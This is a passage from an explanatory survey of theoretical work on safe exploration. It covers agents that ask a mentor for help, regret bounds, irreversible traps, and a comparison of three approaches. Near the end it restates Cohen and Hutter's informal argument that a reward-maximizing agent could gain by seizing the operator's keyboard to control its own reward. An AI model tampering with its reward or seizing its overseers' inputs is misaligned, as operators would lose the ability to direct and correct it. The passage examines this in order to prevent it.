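The constants are large, though. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound falls below 10% of the available reward only when the horizon reaches about 280 billion steps. This assumes that the bound's unspecified constant is 1 and that recoverable mistakes lose no reward.

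### From predicting the mentor to staying out of traps

A learner in a complicated world may never see exactly the same state twice, so a model with finitely many states isn't enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* allows infinitely many states and assumes the agent is never reset. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the mentor opens the good door and the agent opens the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly T.

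The proof has three steps, and each one reduces a harder problem to an easier one:

1. **Predicting the mentor with few labels.** The agent starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and expects to see the right answer every time. It asks the mentor at random in a share k/T of rounds and trains the learner only on those answers. A learner that would make at most d mistakes with every answer visible now makes at most dT/k on average, for the same reason as in the apple-tasting conversion.
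2. **Acting only in familiar states.** The agent applies the familiarity check that Plaut and colleagues used for catastrophes in a fixed sequence of cases, and asks the mentor if the nearest comparable state is further away than a threshold ε. The new proof works with any suitable learner from step 1, whereas the earlier one covered a single algorithm.
3. **Staying close to the mentor's path.** A wrong action in a familiar state changes the chances of what happens next by at most L·ε, where L says how fast the consequences of copying the mentor can change with distance. Adding this up over all the wrong actions gives a total R. In any round, the chance that the agent is in a given set of states is then within R of the mentor's. The agent therefore loses at most about R of reward per round, or T·R in total.

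The third step keeps the same algorithm and shows that any agent whose total added risk shrinks to zero, however the dangers are arranged, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

Suppose there are a million rounds, states lie on a line between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and both d and L are 1. Under the theorem, the agent then asks at random in about 3.2% of rounds, and ε is 0.001. On average, the agent takes at most 32 wrong actions, each of which changes the chances of the next state by at most 0.1%. The added risk comes to about 3.2%, so the agent's regret is at most about 31,700 out of a possible million. It also asks about 2,000 times because a state is unfamiliar. In the two-door world, it always asks in the first round because it has no earlier state to compare with.

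In n dimensions, the regret and the number of requests both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. With ten dimensions, the average regret per round would take about 10²² rounds to fall to 10%, ignoring constants.

The regret bound is also weaker when a small step separates safe ground from a cliff, because L has to be large and the bound grows in proportion to L. With L = 1,000 in the one-dimensional example, the bound guarantees nothing for streams shorter than a trillion rounds.

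According to the paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Like the earlier algorithm, it takes a lot of computation, and the familiarity check needs exact distances between states. The agent also learns only from the mentor's answers. A person is more careful after mild food poisoning, but the model doesn't include experiences that are bad without being catastrophic.

### What each guarantee needs

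The three remedies make different assumptions and promise different things:

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Follows some policy on a countable list, and must not cause the event that people fear | Never enters a trap, and sometimes acts optimally | Follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn |
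| Possible worlds | A countable list, which can include very complicated worlds | A finite list, with finitely many states | Infinitely many states, without a list of worlds |
| Similarity between states | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, with a way to measure distance |
| Reward compared with | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The best possible policy | The mentor, from the start |
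| Speed | Only in the limit | A rate | A rate |

Kosoy uses the most ambitious benchmark, the best possible policy. The learner approaches it even if its advisor rarely acts optimally, because the advisor's safe actions define an area in which the learner can look for a better policy. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* only tries to match its mentor.

Kosoy's regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses and not on the number of states, although *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also states that it grows linearly with the number of states. Not depending on the number of states may not be much of an advantage in practice, because a world with more states usually allows more hypotheses.

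All three need some prior knowledge, just as SafeOpt needed a safe starting point. Here much of it comes from the mentor. If the mentor can recognize danger as it arises, Cohen and colleagues consider letting the mentor block bad actions a better solution than their own agent. But they note that a person may avoid a complicated disaster only because they would never think of taking the steps that lead to it. Such a person is a safe mentor for an agent that copies what they do, but may fail to object when an agent proposes those steps.

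### What the papers claim about AI systems

All four papers are written with artificial agents in mind, but their theorems are about idealized learners. Kosoy's examples are spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a simulation may leave out something that matters and a single failure may be unacceptable.

Cohen and colleagues make the broadest claim, that the danger of exploration is fundamental and won't go away as AI advances, because their theorem doesn't depend on the world being simple. The theorem shows that even a better algorithm can't be safe and also guarantee eventual optimality in every computable world, but it doesn't apply to systems without that guarantee. Even in the grid experiment, the agents could only approximate the planning that the theory calls for. The paper ends by comparing AI agents to children, whose parents try to keep the world safe enough that a mistake leads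 to a broken arm rather than a broken neck.

Cohen and Hutter offer an informal argument about AI agents that interfere with their own rewards. Suppose an operator types an agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent might consider two possible worlds, one where its reward is whatever is typed and another where its reward reflects the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which world it is in. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would judge the seizure by the second world, where it presumably earns little. Cohen and Hutter say this argument doesn't settle the matter and ask for more rigour.

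*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists self-driving cars, surgical robots, autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI among its motivating examples. It recommends that such systems recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help, which is practical where a doctor or backup driver is already present. The theorem supports this advice for an agent that can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, but the paper describes detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem.
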